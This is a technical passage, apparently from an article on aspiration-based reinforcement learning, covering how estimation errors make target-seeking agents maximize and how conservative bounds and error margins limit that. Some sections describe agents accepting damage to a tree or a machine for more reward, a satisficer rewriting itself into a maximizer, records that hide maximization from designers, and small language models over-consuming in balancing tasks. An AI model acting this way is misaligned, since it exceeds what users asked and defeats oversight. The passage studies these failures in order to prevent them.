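The closest real counterpart to this example is a small set of experiments from 2023. Clément Dumas ran them during a final-year bachelor's internship under Heitzig, according to *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Dumas wanted to turn Q-learning and its neural-network version, DQN, into methods for reaching a stated return. The experiments used three environments.

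| Environment | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated bandit | Choose among several options for a fixed number of rounds | A fixed amount for each option, plus normally distributed noise |
| Boat race | Move around a small track marked with arrows | 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow, −1 for any other move |
| Empty room | Walk to a goal in the corner | 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) on arrival, 0 if the agent never arrives |

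Dumas scaled the rewards so that the best policy had a return of 1. Most results are averages over ten training runs, with 100 test episodes per run.

#### Fixing the relative position

The simplest agent had no target for its return. It kept a number λ fixed throughout the episode and, at each step, mixed actions so that their average value lay a fraction λ of the way from the lowest action value to the highest. With λ = 1 it was an ordinary Q-learner, and with λ = 0 it minimized its return.

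A designer who knew how λ affected the return could set a target this way, without an update rule. In the repeated bandit, the return was linear in λ, as expected, because the agent's choices there don't affect its later options. In the boat race, the return appeared to grow with the square of λ.

A small example shows how expected return can depend on the square of λ. With probability λ, the agent takes an action that leads to a second state, where it collects 20λ on average. Its expected return is therefore λ × 20λ = 20λ², so a λ of 0.5 gives 5, a quarter of the maximum of 20 rather than half. The results for the empty room also looked roughly quadratic, but they were noisy and dropped at λ = 1, where ordinary DQN was unstable. Because the relation between λ and return varied between environments, Dumas moved on to agents that pass on an explicit aspiration.

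#### Too pessimistic at first

The next agent used the rescaling update and learned three sets of values together. One set estimated the return of its own policy. The other two estimated the return if it took the highest-valued or the lowest-valued action in the next step and then continued with its own policy. The policy and all three sets depended on each other, so an error in one set could spread to the others.

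In the repeated bandit, the agent's values were too low, so it underestimated what it could reach. If its aspiration was 0.5 but it valued its best action at only 0.2, the rescaling update worked from the 0.2 and dropped the other 0.3 of the target. As the agent explored less during training, it got stuck with a policy that missed its target.

Dumas changed the update so that the agent carried over the missing part. Without discounting, the corrected rule is

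next aspiration = rescaled aspiration + (current aspiration − estimated value of the action).

This removed the pessimism, but it also made the agent choose the highest-valued action early in training, when all values were small and even the best action seemed to leave it short of its target.

As a result, in the bandit training runs the agent began each episode with maximizing actions, whatever its target, and collected too much. Later in training it started to avoid rewards toward the end of each episode, which lowered its return until the average was close to the target. The harvest agent that underestimates its yields behaves similarly under subtraction, with high effort first and none at the end. In both cases, an average return close to the target can hide extreme behaviour within the episode.

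#### Blending the two updates

Dumas then compared subtraction with the corrected rescaling rule by means of a parameter ρ. Leaving out discounting again, the agent computes

next aspiration = current aspiration − (1 − ρ) × reward received − ρ × (estimated value of the action − rescaled aspiration).

This is subtraction when ρ = 0, and when ρ = 1 the agent deducts what it expected the step to contribute, which on average amounts to rescaling. A second parameter, μ, smoothed changes in λ between steps during learning to keep the agent from switching between maximizing and minimizing.

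To score each combination of ρ and μ, Dumas trained agents for ten different aspirations and calculated

error = √(average of (average return − aspiration)²).

A perfect agent would have an error of 0. If an agent missed half of its targets by 0.2 and met the others, its error would be √(0.5 × 0.04) = 0.14, on a scale where the maximum return is 1.

A low ρ was crucial for a low error, while μ had no consistent effect. So subtraction worked better than rescaling, although only rescaling is guaranteed to meet a feasible target when the values are exact. A subtraction agent whose values are too low may choose maximizing actions at first, but unlike a rescaling agent, it can recover if it can stop collecting rewards in time.

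The error measure compares only average returns, so the agent that tosses a coin on both days to buy one apple would have an error of 0. We cannot tell from these scores how much the return varied between episodes, or whether an agent met its target by mixing very high and very low returns.

#### 100,000 steps and a million

Toward the end of the internship, Dumas tried a more stable design, first training two networks separately, each with its own fixed λ, to supply the lower and upper ends of the intervals. The agent could then accept any aspiration between those ends without further training.

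In the earlier comparison, which used this design, rescaling agents caught up with subtraction agents only after a million training steps. The policies behind the bounds had already settled after 100,000 steps, so the improvement most likely came from the values. Policies that look right are therefore not enough reason to stop training.

We can reproduce this pattern in the harvest task. Suppose the agent knows the true yield of each effort and starts with a value of 0 for every later state. In each pass, it goes through the rounds from first to last and sets the value of every effort to its yield plus the current estimate for the next round. Information about later yields therefore moves back only one round per pass. After one pass, the highest value in each round is 2. After two passes, it is 4 in every round except the last. The first round reaches the correct value of 12 only after six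 passes. But full effort already has the highest value after the first pass, so the maximizing policy is correct from then on.

The table shows what happens if we stop the learning early and give the agent an aspiration of 4.

| Passes | Estimated interval in the first round | Return under rescaling | Return under subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 2] | target refused | target refused |
| 2 | [0, 4] | 12 | 4 |
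| 3 | [0, 6] | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | [0, 8] | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | [0, 10] | 4.8 | 4 |
| 6 | [0, 12] | 4 | 4 |

After three passes, the agent that rescales still has an aspiration of 4 when it begins the fourth round, although it has already collected 4. Its estimate for each of the first four rounds covers only three rounds of work. Rescaling keeps the aspiration two thirds of the way up the interval, which has not yet begun to shrink. This error does not affect subtraction, because subtraction deducts only what the agent has received.

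In the empty room, the only reward comes at the end. An agent that subtracts each reward from its target therefore has nothing to subtract until the episode is over, so it cannot use its own results to correct a bad estimate along the way. This may also have contributed to the poor results there, which Dumas attributes to the two networks having learned from different parts of the room.

#### What came afterwards

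These small, early experiments used simple environments and a standard network with mostly default settings, and Dumas concluded that the method was not yet stable enough to replace a maximizing agent. The evidence for the effect of low values is suggestive, but nobody varied the size of the error while keeping everything else the same.

Heitzig then switched from learning agents to agents that plan with a known model of the world, which worked much better. *aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*, the opening post of Heitzig's sequence, explains that the earlier problems had more to do with the learning algorithms than with the target-seeking policies the researchers wanted to study. SatisfIA still includes reinforcement learning in its research programme, and Dima and colleagues mention preliminary results suggesting that an agent with one metric could learn its reference values.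 But no full successor to the 2023 experiments appears to have come out.

More recent work on satisficing mostly addresses other problems. Shinriki and colleagues study an agent that looks for rewards of at least a certain level, so collecting too much does not count as a failure. *Sat-EnQ* (2025) uses satisficing to prepare for maximizing. It trains several small networks with a limit on how fast their values can grow, combines them into a larger network, and then trains that network with Double DQN. In its tests, half of the ordinary DQN runs failed catastrophically, but none of the Sat-EnQ runs did. Holding early values down can therefore help a maximizer. But a target-seeking agent that used those values before the final stage of training could refuse feasible targets or, if it rescaled its aspiration, collect far too much.

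## How an estimation error turns a limited target into maximization

An agent with a limited target can act like a maximizer without any change to its goal. If it believes the target is higher than any return it can reach, it aims for the highest return it thinks it can get, because that is the closest to the target. This makes sense if the belief is true, but if the belief comes from an estimation error, the agent maximizes even though moderate actions would have met the target.

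### Clipping to the top of the interval

Suppose an agent with one metric uses the rescaling update and receives an aspiration above its estimated interval. If it clips the aspiration instead of refusing it, its aspiration in the starting state s becomes V̂max(s). From then on it acts as a maximizer:

1. V̂max(s) is the largest Q̂max(s, a) among the available actions. Only an action with this value can serve as the over-achieving action, so the agent takes a highest-valued action with certainty.
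2. The aspiration for that action is Q̂max(s, a), the top of the action's interval, so λ = 1.
3. Rescaling gives the next state s′ the aspiration V̂min(s′) + 1 × (V̂max(s′) − V̂min(s′)) = V̂max(s′). This is the top of the next interval, so the argument starts again from there.

The value λ = 1 is therefore absorbing, meaning the agent cannot leave it once it gets there. The same is true of λ = 0, where the agent always takes a lowest-valued action. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer point out that clipping to either end of a single action's interval has the same effect. This is why the shopping agent that walked to the market behaved like a minimizer there.

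The proof holds only if V̂max(s) equals the highest action value, which may not hold if an agent learns its state values separately. If V̂max is too low in some state, the aspiration falls inside the best action's interval and λ drops below 1. If V̂max is too high, every action falls short of the aspiration, and the agent again clips the aspiration to the top of the interval.

An estimate that is too narrow can also cause maximization when the target lies well inside the state's interval. Suppose an agent has an aspiration of 5 and can choose between action A, with the interval [0, 4], and action B, with the interval [6, 10]. It has to mix them with equal probability, so half the time it takes A and then maximizes, and half the time it takes B and then minimizes. A third action with the interval [3, 7] would let it avoid both extremes. But if the agent wrongly estimates this interval as [3,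 4], it believes it has no moderate way to meet its target.

In the harvest task, the agent that expects a yield of x/3 estimates its first interval at [0, 6], so an aspiration of 9 looks infeasible, although an effort of 2.25 in each round would meet it. The table shows three ways the agent might handle this aspiration.

| Round | Effort: clips to 6, rescales | Total | Effort: keeps 9, subtracts | Total | Effort: clips to 6, subtracts | Total |
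|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 9 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 6 |

The agent that rescales works at full effort throughout and returns 12, the largest possible harvest. An agent that subtracts can still end at 9, but only if it remembers the original target and uses the clipped one only to choose its effort. It then works at full effort for four rounds before its tally shows that it can slow down. If it replaces the target with 6 at the start, it ends at 6 instead of 9.

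Under rescaling, this agent gets a return of twice its aspiration until the aspiration reaches 6. Any aspiration of 6 or more, such as 9 or 100, leads to the same six rounds of full effort.

Overestimation has the opposite pattern. The agent that expected a yield of x and aimed for 15 ended at full effort under subtraction but not under rescaling. So a designer who doesn't know whether the agent's estimates are too high or too low cannot rule out maximization by choosing one update over the other.

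### The nearest point to an unreachable target

An agent with several metrics can replace an unreachable target with the nearest point in its feasible set. Mathematicians call this projection, and clipping is the single-metric case.

Let t be the target, let F be the feasible set, which is convex, and let q be the point of F nearest to t. The difference w = t − q gives a weight for each metric, equal to the amount by which q falls short in that metric. Now take any other point z in F. If z had a higher weighted sum than q, moving a little way from q toward z would bring us closer to t. Because F is convex, the points on the way belong to F, so q would not be the nearest point. Therefore q has the highest weighted sum in the whole feasible set:

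w · q ≥ w · z for every z in F.

This also applies to each policy the agent uses to reach q. If it mixes several policies, their weighted sums average to the maximum and none can exceed it, so they must all equal it. An agent that aims for the nearest point therefore follows only policies that maximize the weighted sum. In their proof about the corners of the feasible set, Dima and colleagues use the related fact that each corner belongs to a policy that maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics.

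For example, the agent with one hour to pick fruit has a triangular feasible set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If someone asks it for a kilogram of apples and a kilogram of oranges, or (1, 1), the nearest feasible point is (0.5, 0.5). Each fruit has a weight of 0.5, so the agent maximizes the total amount of fruit and never rests. An agent that mistook the feasible set for a square would accept (1, 1) unchanged and discover the shortfall later.

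The result also depends on the units. If the agent recorded apples in kilograms and oranges in grams, it would still pick a kilogram of fruit in total, but the shortfall in oranges would be recorded as a number a thousand times larger. The nearest point would then be almost a kilogram of oranges and about a milligram of apples.

#### Trading one metric for another

Picking as much fruit as possible may be harmless. Projection is more dangerous when one of the metrics measures damage, because the agent may accept damage to get closer to an unreachable target.

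Suppose an agent can idle, pick a kilogram of apples carefully, or pick two kilograms carelessly and break a branch. It can also mix these policies. The user always asks for no broken branches but varies the amount of apples.

| Target (apples, branches) | Nearest feasible point | Weights | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | none | picks carefully |
| (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 and −0.5 | picks carefully or roughly with equal probability |
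| (4, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 and −1 | picks roughly |

The agent trades apples against branches, although the user never asked it to. The more a request for apples exceeds what the agent can pick, the less weight the agent gives the tree relative to the apples. A designer who overestimates how many apples the agent can pick could easily make such a request.

An agent that underestimates what it can achieve can make the same trade even when it could have met its target. Suppose it correctly predicts the damage but expects either way of picking to yield only half the apples it actually would. Asked for (1, 0), it expects careful picking to give (0.5, 0) and rough picking to give (1, 1). The nearest point to the target in its estimated set is (0.6, 0.2), so it picks roughly with a probability of 20%. It actually averages 1.2 kilograms of apples and 0.2 broken branches, whereas careful picking alone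 would have met the target exactly.

An agent that projects onto a reference simplex maximizes the weighted sum only over mixtures of its reference policies, so if those policies are moderate, the result is too.

#### Learning to get as close as possible

A learning agent can end up in the same position without estimating its feasible set. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) presents APPROPO, a method for bringing an agent's expected measurements into a convex target region, or as close to it as possible. In each repetition, the method adjusts the weights of the measurements according to how far the latest policy was from the target, then uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to look for a policy that maximizes the new weighted sum. After T repetitions, the agent has T policies. At the start of each episode, it picks one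 at random and follows it to the end.

The average result is provably at most slightly further from the target region than the closest achievable point. The excess consists of a term that shrinks as 1/√T and terms for errors in the learning algorithm and the measurements.

If we applied this method to the target (1, 1) in the fruit example, every policy would fall short by at least one kilogram in total. The weights would settle around equal positive values, and every new policy would then spend the full hour picking. If the target were a feasible (0.3, 0.3), the policies would meet it on average. The agent could pick only apples in 30% of episodes, only oranges in another 30%, and nothing in the rest. Each of these policies still maximizes some weighted sum, and only their average is moderate, as with the coin toss between the maximizing and the minimizing policy.

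Miryoosefi and colleagues also describe a less demanding variant, in which the learning algorithm looks only for a policy whose weighted sum is high enough. If it finds none, the method reports that the target is infeasible. In practice, they stop the algorithm when it has run for too long without success. A weak learning algorithm could therefore cause the method to reject a feasible target, but this variant does not go on to maximize when the target is out of reach.

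### A penalty that keeps growing

Many methods for constrained reinforcement learning use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the method adjusts until the agent satisfies a constraint. The agent maximizes its main objective plus the multiplier times the constrained metric. After each update, the multiplier rises in proportion to the shortfall, or falls if the agent exceeds the required level. If the agent cannot satisfy the constraint, the shortfall never disappears and the multiplier keeps rising.

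We can see this in the harvest task by giving the agent a reason to work less. Suppose an effort of x causes x² units of wear on the machine, and the designer wants as little wear as possible while keeping the total harvest at or above a threshold. With a multiplier of μ, the agent chooses the effort that maximizes

μ × 2x/3 − x²,

which is x = μ/3, up to the limit of 3. The total harvest over six rounds is then 4μ/3, up to 12. After each episode, μ rises by 0.1 × (threshold − harvest).

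| Updates | μ with a threshold of 9 | Effort | μ with a threshold of 12.5 | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 1.71 | 7.1 | 2.38 |
| 100 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 12.9 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 57.9 | 3 |

With a threshold of 9, the multiplier settles at 6.75 and the agent makes an effort of 2.25, as before. A threshold of 12.5 is only slightly above the true maximum of 12, but it leaves a shortfall of at least 0.5 after every episode. The multiplier therefore rises by at least 0.05 per update and exceeds 50 after 1,000 updates.

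Raising μ above 9 can still do harm, even though the agent already works at full effort, because μ is also the amount of wear it will accept for one more unit of harvest. At 57.9, it would accept more wear for a single unit than the 54 units that six rounds of full effort cause. Suppose the agent discovers that running the machine without oil would add 0.2 to the harvest and 5 units of wear. It would decline with a multiplier of 6.75, since it would accept at most 1.35 units of wear for that gain, but it would agree with a multiplier of 57.9, which raises the limit to 11.6.

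A designer who believes that full effort yields 3 per round could easily set a threshold of 12.5, since the maximum would seem to be 18. An underestimate can cause the same problem if the method calculates the shortfall from predicted returns. An agent that expects a yield of x/3 predicts at most 6, so with a threshold of 9 the predicted shortfall is always at least 3. The multiplier rises by at least 0.3 per update and reaches 300 or more after 1,000 updates, even though the agent has long been harvesting more than 9. Calculating the shortfall from measured harvests prevents this, but does not help with a threshold that is truly out of reach.

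Capping the multiplier limits the damage. Miryoosefi and colleagues similarly keep the length of their weight vector at or below 1. In the harvest example, an agent with a cap of 10 could still work at full effort, but it would not run the machine without oil, because the gain from doing so would be worth only 2.

The APPROPO experiments did not test unreachable constraints. They compared APPROPO with RCPO, a method that uses Lagrange multipliers, in a small simulated world where a Mars rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. Both methods had to keep the probability of a collision at or below 0.2, and APPROPO also had to achieve a reward of at least −0.17, slightly less than RCPO had achieved. Both methods met the safety constraint and reached similar rewards after about 8,000 steps.

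### Satisficers and the incentive to maximize

So far, the agent has maximized because it saw no other way to get close to its target. A satisficer may choose maximization even when its target is modest, because nothing in its goal counts against a higher return. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer that can rewrite its own program. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so turning itself into a maximizer will not lower the satisficer's expected utility. Rewriting itself may also be simpler than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers find a very reliable way to rule this out.

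Several readers objected that a satisficer has no reason to change if it already expects to meet its target. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer is an action that meets the target, while remaining a satisficer might not meet it. The argument is therefore strongest when the satisficer would miss its target by deciding in its usual way.

A reader called BruceyB gave an example of this. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips, takes part in a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10 instead. Once she has won the toss, 9 is enough, so she takes it. Her expected total before the toss is therefore (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would choose the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer before the game starts, or by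 committing to the same plan.

The SatisfIA researchers cite Armstrong's argument as a reason to give an agent a target expected return instead of a minimum one. If the harvest agent has an aspiration of exactly 9 and knows that a maximizer would return 12, turning itself into a maximizer would make it miss its target by 3. One of Armstrong's readers made the same suggestion, with a goal satisfied only by an expected total between 8 and 11. Armstrong regarded such an agent as a maximizer with a bounded utility function and thought the disagreement was mostly about words. The distinction still matters for behaviour because an agent with an upper limit has a reason not to exceed it.

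The rescaling update also removes Sally's problem. Her feasible interval before the toss is [8.5, 9]. With an aspiration of 8.75, λ is 0.5, so if she wins she chooses between 9 and 10 with equal probability, and her average over both outcomes of the toss is exactly 8.75. She does not need to rewrite herself, because the update already takes the possible loss into account. But with an aspiration of 9, λ is 1 and she always holds out for the second prize. A two-sided target at the top of the interval requires maximization, just as a minimum set there does.

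The SatisfIA reply also depends on accurate estimates. The harvest agent that expects a yield of x/3 believes a maximizer would return 6. With an aspiration of 9, it would conclude that maximizing gets it closest to its target, so it would have the same incentive as Armstrong's satisficers to rewrite itself as a maximizer. The reply therefore works for targets the agent correctly believes are within reach. It does not prevent an agent from clipping to the top of an interval or projecting onto the edge of a feasible set, since both happen because the target appears out of reach. It also does not stop a multiplier from growing while the shortfall remains.

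Even with a two-sided target, an agent could build or hire a maximizer to do part of its task, and the maximizer could continue after the target has been met. The SatisfIA researchers acknowledge that an agent might cause others to maximize, but treat this as outside the scope of their project.

### Why the change is easy to miss

A rescaling agent believes it is on schedule whatever it receives, so a designer cannot tell from the agent's own records that it is maximizing. The harvest agent collects 12, which is 3 more than its original target of 9. But its records show only that it replaced 9 with 6 and that its aspiration then fell by 1 per round, reaching 0 at the end. A designer who sees only these figures would think the agent did its best with an ambitious target and fell short by 3.

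In each round at full effort, the agent gains 1 more than it expected, so the local residual at the top of the interval is −1. Over six rounds, these extra gains add up to the full difference between the clipped aspiration of 6 and the return of 12.

Another check is to change the target and see whether the agent behaves differently. If the harvest agent makes the same effort for a target of 7 as for a target of 9, its effort no longer depends on the target. This does not prove that its estimates are wrong, because an agent with correct estimates would also behave the same way for any two targets above 12. A growing multiplier is easier to detect, since the designer can plot it during training and see that it does not settle.

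### Language models in balancing tasks

Some language models have drifted from balancing toward maximization in simple tasks, although we do not know whether they misjudged what they could reach. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models released in 2024. The models received the current measurements and rewards as text and replied with the amounts to consume or harvest. Each model attempted each of four tasks ten times, with 100 steps per attempt.

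| Task | Goal | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Keep a fluctuating quantity near a set level | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Keep two independent quantities near their set levels | Both often consumed far too much of one and neglected the other |
| Two harvests | Balance two goods that each bring diminishing returns | Both often harvested only one good |
| Sustainability | Harvest a resource while letting it regrow | One model took too little, the other too much |

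The task with two targets most closely resembles a target-seeking agent's situation. The rewards fell if a quantity went too far above its target, so the models were not following an instruction to maximize. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began consuming the second at nearly every step. By step 98, that quantity was 229 units too high. In another run, the model increased its consumption by 5 units at a time, with a few interruptions, until it consumed 325 units in a single step. The second quantity ended almost 11,000 units above its target, while the first ended 3 units above.

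The models also settled on one good when they had to balance two harvests. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with fairly even harvests, but from step 11 it put its whole allowance of 10 units into the first good and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint that the goods needed balancing improved the results considerably, though GPT-4o mini still switched to a single good in one run with the hint.

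Pihlakas and Kuriakose found that a model usually did not recover after such a switch. This resembles an agent stuck at λ = 1, but the resemblance is only weak evidence about the cause. They suggest that the models may copy their own recent actions, fall back on maximization when confused, struggle to represent two objectives at once, or drift into unusual internal states during repetitive tasks. Estimation error is not among their hypotheses, and they did not ask the models to estimate what they could achieve.

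Details of the two-target task also make misjudged feasibility a doubtful explanation. The models could see how far each quantity was above its target. An agent that kept a tally would have stopped consuming a quantity already too high, even if it wrongly believed the target was out of reach, because consuming nothing would come closest to the target. An agent that rescaled from λ = 1 would have continued, but we have no evidence that either model used anything like that rule. The paper also presents selected examples of failure without overall rates, and some runs succeeded to the end, so we cannot tell how common the drift was.

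## Conservative estimates and error margins

A designer who cannot make an agent's estimates exact can at least try to make them err in the safe direction. For a maximizer, low estimates are safe, because its return falls short of an estimate only when the estimate is too high. A target-seeking agent estimates an interval of achievable returns, so a conservative estimate must narrow the interval by lowering the top and raising the bottom.

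Pessimistic methods built for maximizers, such as Conservative Q-Learning, lower the values of uncertain actions. If they are applied to both ends of an interval, only the upper end becomes conservative. Suppose the harvest machine runs at an effort of at least 1, so the true interval is [4, 12]. An agent that subtracts 1 from all its values gets [3, 11] and accepts an aspiration of 3.5, although it cannot collect less than 4. The conservative interval is [5, 11]. A designer can get the lower end from the same software by learning the highest value of the negated metric and reversing its sign. The true value is −4, which a pessimistic method lowers to −5, so the lower end becomes 5.

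### Ensembles of estimates

One way to get a pessimistic value is to train several networks separately and compare their estimates. For the top of the interval, the agent takes the lowest estimate for each action, then the highest of these. For the bottom, it takes the highest estimate for each action, then the lowest of these.

The order in which the agent minimises over networks and maximises over actions matters. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the networks' errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. If the agent first takes the lowest estimate for each action and then picks the highest of these, the result is too high only when all m networks overvalue the same action, which has probability 1 − (1 − 1/2^m)^10.

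| Networks | Chance that the top is too high |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 1% |

If the agent instead takes the highest value from each of five networks and uses the lowest of those, its estimate of the maximum is still too high in 99.5% of cases. Nearly every network overvalues some action, though the action differs between networks.

Networks that learn from the same data share many of their errors, and an ensemble cannot detect those. If ten networks have all learned that an effort of x yields x, they all estimate the top of the return set at 18, so the lowest estimate is also 18. When the networks' errors are independent, adding networks tends to push the lowest estimate further below the true value, and the agent then refuses targets it could have met.

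### Counting rollouts

A designer can avoid choosing among noisy values by evaluating a fixed policy. They let the agent follow it for many episodes, called rollouts, and average the returns. The average is unbiased if the designer chose the policy beforehand. If they tried ten policies and kept the one with the highest average, they need fresh rollouts of that policy to get an unbiased estimate.

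Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent values, gives a sufficient number of rollouts. If the returns span a range of R, and the average may be wrong by more than h with a probability of at most δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ R² / (2h²) × ln(2/δ).

If returns span a range of 12, about 1,060 rollouts (288 × ln 40) for each policy and state are enough to estimate the mean return to within 0.5 with 95% confidence.

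| Error allowed | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 266 |
| 0.5 | 1,063 |
| 0.25 | 4,250 |
| 0.1 | 26,560 |

Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts, but the number needed grows fairly slowly as the required confidence rises. To have 95% confidence in 1,000 estimates at once, the designer needs about 3,050 rollouts for each, compared with 1,063 for a single estimate.

The formula allows for the most variable returns possible, where half the episodes return 0 and the other half 12. If the designer knew that the returns were roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, 16 rollouts would be enough. In the harvest task, where nothing is random, one rollout is enough.

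Two policies evaluated this way give the agent an interval of estimated returns. If it picks one of them at random at the start and follows it to the end, its expected return is within 0.5 of its aspiration, because an average of two errors cannot exceed the larger one. Rescaling at every step is less reliable, because the estimates for an action and for the next state can be wrong by 0.5 in opposite directions, leaving a local residual of 1. Over six steps, with the final state's value known to be 0, the residuals could add up to 5.5.

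### Bounds from both sides

Rollouts can show that a return is achievable, but not that a higher one is impossible. An agent with a model of the environment can calculate both. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) does this for several metrics at once, using the weighted sums described earlier to build inner and outer approximations of the set of achievable returns. The feasibility of returns between the two approximations is still unknown.

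In their example, a system can end up in either of two goal states, and the question is whether some policy reaches the first with a probability of at least 0.2 and the second with at least 0.7. With equal weights of 0.5, the best policy achieves (0.4, 0.6), a weighted sum of 0.5. The target's weighted sum is only 0.45, so it may still be achievable. A second weighting that favours the second goal gives a policy that achieves (0.1, 0.9). Choosing between the two policies with a fair coin toss achieves (0.25, 0.75), which meets both requirements. The first weighting would have ruled out a target of (0.4, 0.7), because its weighted sum of 0.55 exceeds the maximum of 0.5.

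The same calculation can map the whole trade-off. Maximizing each probability separately gives the same two policies and shows that no policy exceeds 0.4 for the first goal or 0.9 for the second. The points in the triangle with corners at (0.4, 0.6), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.9) are still undecided. A third calculation, with equal weights, shows that no policy's two probabilities add up to more than 1, which rules out all of the triangle except the edge between (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9).

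Forejt and colleagues stop when the gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance, which was 0.0001 in their experiments. Their largest model had almost 2.5 million states, and mapping its trade-off between two metrics took 11 steps and about an hour and a half. Problems with three metrics took up to 61 steps. The number of steps can grow exponentially in the worst case.

Their targets are minimum or maximum levels, which only require weights that push each metric in its desired direction. An agent with a two-sided aspiration also needs weights of the opposite sign. Without them, the outer approximation stays open on one side. With one metric, a weight of 1 gives the top of the interval and a weight of −1 gives the bottom.

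#### When the solver is not exact

An outer bound is valid only if the solver finds the best policy for each weighting. *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning Under Uncertainty* (Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues, 2014) therefore raises the bound by the solver's possible error. Suppose a solver guarantees at least 90% of the maximum and finds a harvest policy that returns 10.8. The true maximum could be as high as 10.8/0.9 = 12. Returns up to 10.8 are achievable, returns above 12 are not, and those in between are undecided.

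The method was tested on small maintenance-planning problems in which two companies had to limit both costs and traffic delays. An exact solver took 40 minutes on average. The approximate version, given 20 seconds for each weighting, took less than three minutes and found a fully optimal set of plans in 42% of cases. But the fast solver had no guarantee, so its error could be measured only by comparing it with the exact one. The method also assumes that the agent can evaluate each policy exactly. If the agent used rollouts instead, it would also have to subtract the sampling error from the 10.8.

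*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) bounds the undiscovered trade-offs for policies that do not randomize, whose achievable returns can have gaps between them. The method repeatedly uses a solver to search for a policy that beats a given point in every metric. If the solver finds none, the method marks everything beyond that point as unreachable, to within a tolerance. If each metric's range is 12 times the tolerance, this takes at most 12² − 11² = 23 steps with two metrics, but up to 87,781 with five.

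A learning-based solver may fail to find a suitable policy even when one exists, which can lead to a wrong exclusion. If a later policy contradicts an exclusion, the method repeats the affected steps. If no later policy exposes the error, it remains, and the agent would refuse feasible targets.

#### Certificates that others can check

The software that computes the bounds can also contain mistakes. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) addresses this by having the software supply a certificate, a list of numbers that anyone can check against a set of linear inequalities. A certificate that a target is feasible can list how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state. Other certificates show that no policy can meet a target. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries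 in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the approach to conditions on endless runs, such as returning to a charging station again and again.

The harvest task has a simple certificate of this kind. To prove that no policy returns more than 12, we assign the value 2k to a state with k rounds left. The value falls by 2 each round, and no effort yields more than 2, so no policy can collect more than the initial value of 12.

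However, a certificate only proves that a claim holds in the agent's model, which may be wrong. An agent that expects a yield of x could supply a flawless certificate that it can reach 18 even if it can't. The designer needs a margin to allow for errors in the model.

### How large a margin

We can use Tε as an error margin, where T is the number of steps and ε is the largest local residual, because the earlier result shows that the expected return misses the aspiration by at most this amount. An agent that aims for V̂max, the top of its estimated interval, therefore gets an expected return of at least V̂max − Tε, so the true maximum is at least this high. Similarly, the true minimum is at most V̂min + Tε. All values from V̂min + Tε to V̂max − Tε are therefore feasible, provided V̂min + Tε ≤ V̂max − Tε.

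For the harvest agent that expects a yield of x, ε is 1, so the margin over six rounds is 6. This lowers the estimated maximum from 18 to 12, which happens to be the true maximum. A more cautious designer who sets ε = 2 lowers the estimate to 6 and excludes half of the true range.

The bottom of the range needs no margin here, because zero effort is known to yield zero return. A designer who applied the same margin to both ends would lose much more.

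| ε | Margin | Accepted range with a margin at the top only | Accepted range with a margin at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | [0, 18] | [0, 18] |
| 1 | 6 | [0, 12] | [6, 12] |
| 2 | 12 | [0, 6] | none |

In long tasks, errors often cancel, so the margin may be larger than necessary. If the errors in different steps were independent, averaged zero and never exceeded 1, a margin of about 24 would cover 100 steps with 95% confidence, compared with 100 under the Tε bound. With six steps, the two margins are almost equal. The harvest agent could not use the smaller margin because it overestimates its yield in every round.

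#### What a margin cannot correct

A margin keeps the agent from accepting impossible aspirations, but it does not correct the return the agent gets. With ε = 1, the agent rightly accepts an aspiration of 9, but if it then steers by its original interval of [0, 18], it still returns only 6 under the rescaling update. Likewise, it accepts 12 and returns 8. Every aspiration it accepts is feasible, but its return falls a third short of each one above 0.

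The agent could instead use the reduced interval to choose its effort. With ε = 1, the aspiration of 9 is three quarters of the way up [0, 12], so the agent chooses an effort of 2.25 and meets its target, but only because the margin exactly cancels the error. With ε = 2, the reduced interval is [0, 6], and an aspiration of 4 leads to a return of 8, as it did for the agent that underestimated its yield.

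A designer who can measure the residuals well enough to choose ε should therefore use the measurements to correct the estimates first, and keep the margin for the remaining uncertainty.

### Requirements with little room to spare

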